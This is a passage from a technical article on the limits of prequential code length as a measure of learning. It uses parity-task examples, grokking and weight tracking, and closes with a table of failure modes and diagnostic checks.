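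### Same predictions, different mechanisms

The prequential code length depends only on the probabilities a network gives to the labels, so two networks that always give the same probabilities have the same code length, even if they differ internally. The EDL paper acknowledges this in a footnote, which limits its claims about absorbed information to predictive compression and excludes information in a network's representations.

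Suppose two networks have learned the parity of positions 1, 2 and 3. One counts the 1s and checks whether the number is odd. The other looks up the three bits in a table with eight rows. They agree on all 2^50 possible inputs, so we can't tell them apart with a longer data set or a held-out test. We would have to intervene inside the networks. For example, erasing one row of the table would affect the answers to only an eighth of the inputs, while the network that counts has no row to erase.

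Other mechanisms agree only on the data at hand. If positions 3 and 4 always contain the same bit in the training data, a network that uses position 4 makes the same predictions as one that uses position 3 and has the same code length. When the two positions vary independently, their predictions differ on half of all inputs. No amount of further data from the original source would reveal this difference.

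Training can also change a network's mechanism while hardly changing the code length. Barak and colleagues trained networks on limited sets of parity examples and observed grokking, in which a network first fits its training labels and only much later starts to predict new ones. By then Bob has all the labels and the training loss is close to zero, so the prequential code length and the regret hardly change. A held-out test does reveal that the network has gone from storing answers to using the rule.

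Code length can also mistake structure for noise while the loss curve is flat. The code length is about one bit per label whether a network is slowly learning a parity or training on random labels. Barak and colleagues distinguished the two cases by tracking the largest change in any weight since the start of training. In their simplified account, the weights on relevant positions drift in proportion to the number of steps t, whereas random fluctuations grow in proportion to √t. The loss starts to fall once the relevant weights outgrow all the others.

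A million training runs also produced no early successes, although a random search would sometimes find the right positions almost immediately. The network was making progress that neither the loss nor the code length showed. Tracking the weights reveals this progress because each position in a parity has its own weights. For a task such as recognizing birds, it is much less clear which weights to watch.

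The following checks can expose the failures described above:

| Failure | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A short rule is slow to learn | The code stays close to the uniform code, sometimes until a sudden drop in loss | Train for longer, try another learner, or plant a rule of known length |
| The learner has already seen the labels | The code is short from the first label | Use new questions, and correct for their difficulty with an older model |
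| The learner uses a shortcut | The code is short, but predictions fail when the data source changes | Shuffle one feature at a time, and test cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer |
| Different mechanisms make the same predictions | None in the code length | Test inputs from outside the training distribution, and intervene inside the network |
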